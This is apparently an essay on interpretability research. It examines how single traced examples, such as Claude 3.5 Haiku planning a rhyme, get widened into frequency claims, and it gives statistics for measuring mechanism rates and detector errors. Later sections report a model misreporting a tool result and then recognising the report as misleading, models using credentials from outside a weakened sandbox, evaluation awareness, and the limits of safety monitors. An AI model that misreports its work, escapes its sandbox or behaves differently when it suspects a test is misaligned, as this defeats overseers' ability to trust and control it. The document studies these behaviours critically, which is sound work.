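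The ladder also does not measure a claim's scope. "The Texas features led the model to say 'Austin' here" is a counterfactual claim about one prompt, while "this layer's activity predicts refusal" is a claim of association that might cover a million prompts. One of the common patterns Joshi and colleagues list is extending findings beyond the set of inputs studied. This is the closest they come to the confusion of existence with prevalence, but their figure of one half counts it together with all the other gaps.

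### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. One person coded all the papers, which did not include the one by Lindsey and colleagues. Eight abstracts only implied causal claims, and two made them explicitly without saying what justified them. In the main text, six papers partly discussed their assumptions and four did not discuss them. None reported a test that could have falsified its causal claim, although three included sensitivity analyses.

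These counts depend partly on how the coder read particular words. The hardest decision was whether to count the phrase "causal interventions" as a claim or only as the name of a method. A looser rule would have moved three of the eight implicit papers into the explicit group.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section, so this result is weak evidence about the full texts. Lin and Liu defend this choice by arguing that readers and reviewers see the abstract first. The coders agreed on the type of causal claim for 80% of the papers, but on whether the authors had disclosed assumptions for only 57%. Corrected for chance, agreement on disclosure was 0.26, where 0 is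 the level expected from guessing.

Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that justifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. This would have helped readers of many of the studies described above. But none of the five items covers the prompt population, so a paper could meet the whole standard and still use "routinely" without giving a count. Neither audit's main figure measures how often authors turn one example into a claim about frequency.

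### Vaguer wording is not always safer

An author who worries about claiming too much might use less specific words, such as "the early layers matter most" instead of a detailed circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* suggests that this helps only a little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares the claims about a circuit that result from different defensible ways of doing the analysis. The claims fall into nine classes, according to where in the network the circuit is and how large it is. If $p_k$ is the share of results in class $k$, the chance that two results drawn at random support different claims is

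$$F = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

This came to 73%, above the 20% limit the study had set in advance. The two most frequent claims contradict each other. In 41% of results, the circuit was spread over many components in the early layers, and in 28%, it was a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Even with the vaguest wording, which allows only two possible claims, pairs of results disagreed 39.5% of the time. This is high, since two claims can disagree at most half the time, and it corresponds to a split of about 73% to 27%. Vague wording hides part of the disagreement without settling it, and a vague claim is less useful even when it is true. Specific wording that names the prompt and the method gives readers a claim they can check.

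### Papers that state their scope

Birardi and Paulo, who swapped features between US states, set a good example in most respects. In their abstract, they name the model and give the number of factual domains (four) and interventions (44,596). In their section on limitations, they say that all four domains involve recalling two linked facts, and that they have not tested the method on longer chains of reasoning, antonyms, code or dialogue. They leave open whether it transfers to other model designs, sets of features and languages. They also say they do not claim to have fully identified the model's mechanism.

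Even so, they write in their list of contributions that the results in four domains show "the generalizability of the technique", although they limit this to one kind of question in the limitations section. They also refer to Gemma-2-2B in the abstract but to Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version, in the limitations section. This matters for a claim about mechanisms because the team that studied planning in code found that the two versions performed differently on tasks that involved planning.

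An abstract can state a study's scope in a few words. Ameisen and colleagues write in theirs that they describe the model's computation "on prompts of interest" and study "simple behaviors of an 18-layer language model". Readers therefore learn, before seeing any results, that the researchers chose the prompts and that the model is small.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also has a checklist that asks authors whether the claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Its guidelines add that claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". Authors may mention more ambitious goals as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached them. But authors fill in the checklist themselves. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) answers "yes" on the grounds that its claims are in the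 abstract and introduction, which does not address whether they match the results.

### Rewriting one sentence

The sentence that models "think ahead" about their future goal states combines an observation, an experiment and a conjecture. Using only what Lindsey and colleagues report about poems, one could replace it with three sentences:

1. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of the "grab it" couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, and suppressing them changed the last word to "habit".
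2. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" led Claude 3.5 Haiku to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.
3. We suspect that other language models also choose rhymes in advance, but we report traces of poems only from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The sentence about the couplet is an existence claim and includes the intervention that supports it. The 70% figure now appears with its sample and clearly refers to steering. The conjecture about other models remains, but readers can tell it is a conjecture.

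None of the three reports how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers would need to count the planned lines in a stated sample of poems to determine that.

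## How do readers and the press widen the claims?

Lindsey and colleagues published their paper on 27 March 2025. Anthropic's plain-language summary and the first news stories appeared the same day. By the end of that day, an observation about one couplet had become a claim about Claude and, in one outlet's headline, a claim about AI. Readers can check how far an account has moved from the evidence by looking at whether it names the model, gives a quantity, changes "can" to "does", and mentions the limits of the method.

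### Anthropic's summary post

Anthropic names Claude 3.5 Haiku twice in the post and otherwise writes "Claude", the name of a family of models. In the part about written reasoning, it mentions a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then describes how "Claude" handled a cosine problem that the researchers had traced only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader could easily conclude that the finding covers both models.

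The post does not include an estimate of how often Claude plans ahead. In a list of three findings near the top, Anthropic writes that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, that "on occasion" it gives an argument designed to agree with the user, and that it "will plan what it will say many words ahead". One good example is enough to support "sometimes". The researchers had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so "sometimes" would have suited the planning sentence too.

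Anthropic introduces the topic by asking whether Claude only predicts the next word or "ever plan[s] ahead." As an answer to that question, "Claude plans ahead" is an existence claim, and one planned rhyme makes it true. Someone who sees the same words in a headline probably has a different question, such as what Claude does when it drafts an email, and the rhyme is little evidence about that.

Anthropic does say that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Anthropic doesn't mention that the published cases are successes or that only about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, though these are the limits that bear on frequency. It also calls the traced tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". Anthropic presumably means that each task illustrates a behaviour, but many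 readers will think of a representative sample, and Lindsey and colleagues call their sample biased.

### From one couplet to "AI"

Some reporters were more careful than the company. Perrigo's *Time* article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, begins with the "grab it" couplet, so readers learn at once that the evidence is a poem. It reports in the past tense that the researchers "observed Claude planning ahead" and leaves open how much further ahead such models could plan. Perrigo is less careful about languages. He writes, as Anthropic had in its post, that models tend to get better at abstracting beyond language as they get larger, although the researchers had compared only two models.

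The Decoder limited the claim to poetry in its headline, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, and its opening sentence named Claude 3.5 Haiku and called the method "a limited view". The programmer Simon Willison also named the model when he introduced the papers on his blog. He made no claim about planning, and wrote of the opposites example only that the similar circuits in three languages were "hinting at an intriguing level of generalization".

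Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* story, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, limits planning to "certain kinds of tasks" and explains the method's weaknesses, including its failure to capture attention, in more detail than Anthropic's post does. But Kahn also extends the findings from one model to most models when he writes that the researchers resolved several questions about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs", work. "Probably" marks this as a guess, but the researchers were more cautious and said they could not guarantee that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples.

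The press can also widen a claim by overstating what the model plans. The researchers had shown a model planning a word at the end of a line. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) still wrote about what the model can do, as an existence claim requires, but described this as the ability "to plan future tasks".

VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* makes the widest claim, with a full headline that adds that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* opens by saying that Claude "thinks ahead to make it rhyme" and "sometimes fakes its logic". Both articles apply "sometimes" to the misleading reasoning but not to the planning, as Anthropic had done.

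The education company DeepLearning.AI covered the research in two newsletter items. *Language model mysteries revealed* describes planning only in poetry and mentions that the methods capture only part of the computation. The text of *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* attributes multi-step reasoning to Claude 3.5 Haiku "and presumably other large language models", but the headline omits both the model's name and the "presumably".

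The table puts the wordings side by side.

| Account | Where | Wording | Subject | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary of findings | "will plan what it will say many words ahead" | Claude | Poetry, in the next sentence |
| Perrigo | Opening | "they observed Claude planning ahead" | Claude | One couplet |
| The Decoder | Headline | "plans ahead when generating poetry" | Claude | Poetry |
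| Simon Willison | Text | "hinting at an intriguing level of generalization" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt in three languages |
| Kahn | Text | "some longer-range planning" | Claude | "certain kinds of tasks" |
| SiliconANGLE | Text | "possesses the ability to plan future tasks" | Claude | When planning is "conducive" |
| VentureBeat | Headline | "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies" | AI | None |
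| IBM | Opening | "thinks ahead to make it rhyme" | Claude | Poetry |
| *Language model mysteries revealed* | Text | "plans ahead when writing poetry" | Claude | Poetry |
| *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* | Headline | "Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps" | Ordinary LLMs | None |

None of these wordings includes a frequency. Most are about as wide as Anthropic's own, so the change from "did" to "does" had mostly happened before the press coverage. The ten accounts are not a random sample of that coverage, so they can't show what share of it widened the claim.

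### Later research

Researchers who wanted to test the finding had to narrow it again, because "Claude plans ahead" is too broad to test in an experiment. Jacopin, for example, split the result into three separate claims before testing it.

Claims can begin to widen in the research paper itself. In 2026, Maar and colleagues called implicit planning "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 open models. They name the models and their sizes, so a careful reader can work out what "universal" covers. The word applies to the models they tested, but not to every line those models wrote. Someone who quotes the phrase alone will probably take it to mean that models plan every line, or that every language model plans.

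### What readers infer from a sentence without a number

Psychologists have studied this kind of wording in their own field. In a 2019 UC Santa Cruz news item, the developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The second phrase is a generic statement, and researchers need data on more children than those in the study to support it. This principle is the title of a psychology article, *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*.

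DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined the titles, abstracts and other short summaries of 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic statement about the results in 89% of the articles. DeJesus (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, reports that 16% of classifiable sentences in abstracts were generic, compared with 40% in the shorter lists of highlights. Authors with larger samples were no more likely to write generically, so readers can't treat a generic sentence as a sign of broad evidence. Authors who described the racial background of their participants wrote generically less often, perhaps because describing whom they studied reminded them whom they had left out, though this is only a correlation.

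In three experiments with 1,578 readers, DeJesus and colleagues found that readers judged a finding more important when it was written as a generic statement than when it was qualified. A qualified version might read "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive to positive information", with a note that this held under certain circumstances.

People also accept generic statements as true on little evidence. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe experiments in which Cimpian and colleagues told people about invented creatures called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them. But participants given only the sentence estimated that over 90% of lorches had purple feathers. The mismatch disappeared when the sentence began with "most".

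This asymmetry could explain much of the widening. A writer who knows that planning features were active in about half of the poems can sincerely write that Claude plans its rhymes. A reader can reasonably take this to mean that it does so in nearly all poems, and neither would notice that the proportion had changed.

Small changes of wording may not stop readers from widening a claim. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults versions of 18 real headlines about health research, such as one reporting that online therapy "helps teens" recover from chronic fatigue syndrome. Adding "some" made the findings seem slightly less general, but changing "helps" to "helped" made no difference. In *Generics in science communication*, however, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested 432 people and two chatbots and found that past-tense conclusions seemed less general by 0.36 points on a five-point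 scale. The results may be compatible, because this drop was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, and Clelland and Haigh tested the public. If so, the past tense in "Claude planned its rhyme" would narrow the claim more for specialists than for laypeople, and "Claude sometimes plans its rhymes" would be safer.

Peters and colleagues also found that psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the same generic statements less broadly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. Scientists who use such statements when writing for colleagues may therefore not realise how broadly other readers will interpret them. Experts from unrelated fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but those groups were smaller than the study's design called for, so the study could have missed a real difference.

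When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. Psychologists evidently write generics much more often than people recommend them.

None of these studies is about interpretability, and their evidence may apply to some interpretability claims better than others. Their generic sentences are mostly about kinds of people or treatments. "AI plans ahead" is similar, but "Claude plans ahead" is closer to "Anna cycles to work", which describes one individual's habits. Readers might take such a sentence to mean "usually" more readily than "always", but nobody seems to have tested how they interpret such sentences about language models.

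### The press release as a source

Health research offers better evidence on where in the chain a claim widens. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They compared three types of statement in each release and story with the article:

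| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that contained it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Findings from animals or cells extended to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

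Sumner and colleagues rated causal claims on a scale that puts "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" one step below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They coded 261 news stories for causal claims, 92 of them based on exaggerated releases. Their percentages imply that about 75 of those 92 stories and about 30 of the other 169 were exaggerated, so roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories were based on exaggerated releases.

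The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The study also measures exaggeration against the journal article, even if the article itself overstates the result. By that measure, Anthropic's sentence about planning would hardly count as exaggerated, because the paper already concludes that models "think ahead".

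Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration in press releases made news coverage more likely. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They covered 69% of releases with a caveat about the causal claim and 51% of those without one, though caveats were rare and this difference is uncertain too.

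The Anthropic case resembles this pattern, since later accounts include "sometimes" where the company had used it and omit it where the company had not. But Kahn, Perrigo and VentureBeat drew on interviews with the researchers as well as the company's post.

### Summaries written by AI

Some readers will see only a chatbot's summary of a paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. That number rose to 80 when the researchers asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. The most common change across models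 was from a quantified statement to a generic one.

Rates varied widely between models. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the excess over the original texts ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and instructions. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the significance threshold, with 40 generalised summaries against 20 abstracts, so it is weak evidence that the model never widens a claim. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries of full medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles.

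This measure is strict, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalisation even when the evidence justifies it. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025, so the rates for today's models could be higher or lower. None of the texts was an interpretability paper. Still, if a paper reports "70% of cases" in one paragraph and says that models "think ahead" in another, a chatbot can easily keep the second and drop the first.

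The later study by Peters and colleagues suggests that chatbots may not help readers narrow the claim either. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generic conclusions as more general than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic as the best wording in 52% of its answers.

### Dismissing the example as an anecdote

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a traced prompt because it is only one. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads this research, told Perrigo that the debate about AI is polarised between people who think models understand as humans do and people who see them as fancy autocomplete. He didn't estimate how many people hold either view.

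The "rabbit" couplet is one poem, chosen by the company that sells the model and traced with a method that usually gives no clear result. These are good reasons to reject "AI plans ahead" as a description of what models usually do. But a reader who thinks language models are only autocomplete can't use them to show that the model wrote this couplet without planning ahead. Rejecting the existence claim requires an objection to the trace itself, such as that the replacement model was unfaithful or the interventions were too strong to reveal the model's normal behaviour.

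The word "anecdote" is partly fair because anecdotes are weak evidence mainly when nobody can check them, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the researchers did report interventions that could have failed.

Other readers may reject the finding because they believe that a model trained to predict the next word cannot plan. A comment in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's post includes one researcher's reply to this idea, which uses an example left out of the paper. Claude answers "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer", which takes the same one-word planning as the "an accountant" sentences that Hanna and Ameisen later tested in open models. Training on next-word prediction therefore rewards what the researcher called "very, very small scale planning".

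The argument removes a reason to think planning is impossible, but it also makes the headlines less impressive. If choosing "an" before "astronomer" counts as planning, then "Claude plans ahead" could be true of many sentences and still mean much less than most readers assume.

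## When is one example enough, and how is a frequency measured?

Whether someone who reads that "Claude plans ahead" needs a frequency depends on what they want to do with the claim. The table lists six uses of a traced prompt, all on the assumption that the trace holds for the original model.

| Use | Is one trace enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting a claim that something never happens | Yes | One counterexample contradicts "never" |
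| Suggesting a hypothesis | Yes | A hypothesis only has to be worth testing |
| Showing that a model has a dangerous mechanism | Yes | This is an existence claim |
| Calling a model safe | No | The claim covers every prompt the model will meet |
| Predicting what a model will do | No | The prediction needs a rate on the prompts in question |
| Trusting a monitor | No | The user needs to know how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms |

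Lindsey and colleagues expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step in explaining a model. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they may be able to test it with simpler tools, such as probes. Researchers could therefore trace a few prompts in detail to learn what to look for, then count how often it appears across many prompts with a method that takes less work.

A safety auditor can also learn a lot from one example. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit flaws in reward models, a trace of one poem connected its extra verse to features that represent those flaws. Someone who found this in a model about to be released would have good reason to delay it, even without knowing how many answers the features affect. But the same prompt would be of little use for checking a repair, because retraining could remove the extra verse while leaving the mechanism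 active on other prompts.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Lindsey and colleagues consider using their method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They say they might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but the method could easily miss the computation that matters. Finding no problem would therefore justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

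Bayes' rule shows how modest. Let $d$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a dangerous mechanism, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after an empty search is

$$\frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s) + (1-d)}$$

Suppose $d$ is 10%, and the researchers have a prompt that would trigger the mechanism. If their chance of understanding the graph is one in four, as it was for Lindsey and colleagues, failing to find the mechanism lowers the 10% to 7.7%. If their method found nine in ten such mechanisms, the same failure would lower it to 1.1%.

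Researchers usually don't know which prompt would trigger the mechanism. If it operates on one prompt in a hundred, failing to find it on a single random prompt leaves the probability that it exists at almost exactly 10%. Failing to find it on 100 random prompts lowers that probability to about 8%, roughly the same as failing to find it on one well-chosen prompt.

Developers' safety arguments contain many negative claims of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown severe misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is very unlikely to be pervasive in its models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more prevalent than the company believes. A trace can show that a model recognised one test, but the argument depends on how often models recognise tests. Barez and colleagues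 list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### Single transcripts in a system card

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports using attribution graphs on "some transcripts of interest", so the researchers chose which conversations to trace. One investigation uses a graph of a single episode to support a reassuring conclusion.

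Automated tests had uncovered a pattern of the model misreporting the results of software tools. In the traced episode, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed it had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive. They found two competing mechanisms in the graph. One used the tool's result to promote 492, and the other promoted 491, which the model had already computed while reading the question. The second mechanism determined the output, and Anthropic concludes that this explains the false report "rather than any intentional deception".

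This plausibly explains one episode, but the question was about a pattern. The model can't have copied an earlier answer in cases where it had not computed one, and it might have misreported those results for a different reason. In its account of the behaviour, Anthropic doesn't report how often it occurred or describe a graph of a second episode.

Anthropic also reports evidence that complicates the benign explanation. Features for deception and false information activated just after the model wrote its corrected answer. The researchers used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in words, and its description included the phrase "subtly wrong answer". When they had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They conclude that once the model had written its report, it recognised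 the report as misleading. These checks agree, but the oracle and the simulated user are both versions of the model under study, so they may share its errors.

The researchers add that they have "no evidence that this behavior generalizes to other forms of deception", though they consider it a theoretical concern. The wording is careful, but a lack of evidence is informative only if someone looked for evidence, and the account does not describe a test for such generalization.

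In another investigation, Anthropic examined one prompt and then five. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia had been active since the word "next". The researchers then applied the oracle to five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, that language appeared in the oracle's descriptions long before the model used it, and more often than other languages did.

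The five conversations show that the model can infer a user's language early and then switch to it. Five successes out of five would imply a frequency of at least 55% if the conversations were a random sample, but all five contained a switch. To find out how often such an inference leads to a switch, researchers would also need conversations in which the model inferred a language and still answered in English.

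Anthropic based its judgement that the model was well aligned on these traces, automated audits of thousands of transcripts, and tests by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no sabotage of safety research in its tests, but warned that a model might do this extremely rarely or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, saw so much evaluation awareness that it declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic published, Apollo said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

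Anthropic now publishes rates for some dangerous behaviours, which makes it possible to compare models in a way that a single transcript could not support. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

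The 3.1% rate applies only to these scenarios, most of which the model could not solve without escaping. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rate also gives no information about the mechanism, which would have to be counted separately.

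### Deciding what to count

Suppose a team wants to measure how often an open model plans its rhymes. Before tracing anything, the team writes down a rule for what counts as planning. The rule might require that the last word of a line can be read from the model's activity before the line begins, and that the line changes when the team removes that information. The rule should also specify the exact version of the model, the unit of counting (here, one line of verse) and when to record "can't say".

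The choice of definition can change the result greatly, as it did when Li and Subramani compared circuits of whole components with circuits of neurons. A team that chooses its definition after seeing the results may unintentionally pick the one that gives the rate it expected. The team can test its definition on pilot prompts, as long as it leaves them out of the final count.

The team also has to define the prompt population precisely enough for another team to draw its own sample, for example "the second lines this model writes after the 5,000 first lines in this file" rather than "poems." A computer then picks lines at random, and the team traces every one, including those with unreadable graphs. If the team leaves out lines that fail to rhyme, it should say so, because the rate then applies only to successful rhymes.

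### How many prompts to draw

For a random sample, the number of prompts needed for a margin of error $E$ at 95% confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \; p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

where $p$ is the true frequency. The team doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it can use 50%, the value that requires the largest sample. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 97 prompts, or roughly 100, and a margin of 5 points takes 385. Halving the margin always takes four times as many prompts.

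Rare mechanisms need a narrower margin of error. If the true frequency is about 3%, a margin of 10 points is useless, and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,120 prompts. If the team finds no cases in 100 prompts, it can rule out frequencies above about 3%, provided its method would have caught every case. If the method catches only a quarter of cases, the limit rises to about 12%.

These numbers assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to give the same result, so each one adds less information. If every template supplies $m$ prompts, the team has to multiply its sample size by

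$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a template. It is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. With five prompts per template and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the team needs 1,155 prompts instead of 385. If $\rho$ were 1, then 385 prompts from 77 templates would be worth only 77.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

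Reading hundreds of graphs by hand takes months, so the team will probably use a program to label the prompts, and the program will make mistakes. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of prompts with the mechanism that it labels correctly. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of prompts without the mechanism that it labels correctly. The observed rate $q$ combines correct detections with false alarms:

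$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction and use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the program finds planning on 50% of the lines, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The estimate of the true rate is then 0.45 divided by 0.65, or about 69%. The observed rate is too low because the program misses 30% of the planned lines and wrongly flags only 5% of the others.

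The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the sampling error by the same 0.65. A margin of 5 points becomes nearly 8, even if the team knows both error rates exactly. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the program does no better than guessing, and the formula divides by zero.

Errors in the specificity matter most when the thing counted is rare, as it often is for safety monitors. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and flags possible harm for later review. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. Its reported false-positive rate is 1%, so its specificity is 99%.

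Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor with these error rates would flag about 1.08% of all conversations, and only about one flag in 14 would be correct. The correction would recover the true rate of 0.1%, but only if the false-positive rate is exactly 1%. With the same number of flags, it would give 0.36% if the false-positive rate were 0.8%, and a negative rate if it were 1.2%. A single harmful conversation that the monitor caught would prove that it can work, but we couldn't estimate any of these rates from it.

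### Use, steering and the prompts left over

The team should measure natural use separately from steerability. For natural use, it traces the unmodified prompt, removes the information about the planned word, and checks whether the line changes. For steerability, it injects a different word and checks whether the model writes towards that word. A model could follow 70% of injected plans but plan only 10% of its lines on its own, so the team can't substitute one rate for the other.

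The Rogan–Gladen correction accounts for wrong labels but not missing ones, so the team also has to report how many prompts it couldn't classify. Readers can then work out the rate among the classified prompts and the lowest and highest possible rates among all prompts, as they can for the coding tasks that Nainani and colleagues labelled.

### Cheaper tracing

Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. Reading 385 graphs would then take 770 hours, or more than 19 working weeks. Their program groups features automatically, which would remove much of this work. On the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A version grouped by hand contained 21 features in five groups.

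To compare the two, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" on the questions for the other 49 states. The swaps succeeded for 40 states with the program's groups for Texas and for 38 with the human ones. Swaps with random features never worked, and swaps with the most influential features worked for at most 6 states. So the program's groups did about as well as the human ones, although only one graph had human labels to compare with.

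The program did less well on some other subjects. Birardi and Paulo developed it on state capitals, where swaps succeeded for 72.8% of pairs, counting the best variant for each pair. The same measure gave 77.8% for books, 41.7% for products and 18.9% for paintings. A team using these groups to compare how often the model reasons in two steps about capitals and about paintings would need separate error rates for each subject. Otherwise, it could mistake a weakness in the program for a difference in the model. These percentages can't be used as the program's sensitivity to natural use, because they measure steering.

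Long conversations pose a different problem, because a standard attribution graph grows with every token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained features on a model's average activity over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. Each turn then has a fixed number of features (128 in their experiments) regardless of its length, and the graph has one set of nodes per turn. This makes it practical to trace many-turn conversations.

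In one example, an assistant's reply from a collection of chatbot conversations gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. When Qwen-2.5-7B processed this reply, the active turn-level features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, but the most active token-level features did not. Der and colleagues found their examples by browsing 316,000 turns for illustrative contrasts, so this one shows only that turn-level features can capture an error that the most active token-level features miss. They also ran a quantitative comparison, in which a language model judged that turn-level features described a turn more completely than token-level features did.

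Averaging suits properties that persist throughout a message, such as its tone or whether it is wrong. It would work poorly for counting planned rhymes, because the "rabbit" features were active only at the line break and would mostly disappear in an average over the whole turn. Using a method that takes little compute can therefore change which mechanisms a team can count.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied tracing to mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on instruction-following, maths, coding and long tasks that involve using tools. For each failure, they looked for the token at which the answer first went wrong and for an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. They then traced the model's preference for the wrong token,

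$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

back through the model's layers, where $\ell$ is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Their method needs no transcoder, which helps it cope with the long tasks, whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens. But its nodes are whole internal states without readable labels, so a graph can show which parts of the input mattered more easily than which concepts the model used.

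About 196 of the 926 failures (21%) met Tan and colleagues' conditions, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across benchmarks. They required that replacing a single token put the model back on a correct path, which excludes failures where the model lacked the knowledge to recover. Their findings may therefore not hold for the other 79%. Even among the usable failures, they conclude that the method is informative in some cases but "not universally applicable".

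### A detector with nothing to check it against

To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need prompts for which they already know whether the model used the mechanism. Doctors can often check a quick test against a slower, more accurate one. Interpretability researchers have no such test for a planned rhyme, so they need substitutes.

Researchers can train a small model to use a known mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did to check their own tests, and count how often a detector finds it. The correct answer is then known for each prompt, but a detector that works on a small model trained for one task may do worse on a large model.

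Researchers can also inject a planned word into the model and check whether the detector finds it. They often have to push features well beyond their normal activity to change the output, so an injected plan is probably easier to detect than a natural one, and the test would then overstate the detector's sensitivity.

Researchers can measure a detector's specificity on text in which the mechanism should have no role, such as prose that doesn't rhyme. But false alarms may be more likely on a couplet that the model improvised, because the couplet contains a rhyme and the model may have active features for it. Using only easy controls would therefore make the specificity look better than it is.

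Researchers can also compare a detector with a second one. The 78% that Business Today reports measures the monitor against another classifier, not against conversations known to be harmful. Suppose the classifier's flags are all correct but it finds only 80% of harmful conversations. The monitor's true sensitivity could then be anywhere from 62%, if it catches none of the conversations the classifier missed, to 82%, if it catches all of them. Two detectors can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the study of benchmark failures, four language models agreed more than 86% of the time on roughly where an answer went wrong, and Tan and colleagues still had people check the models' choices.

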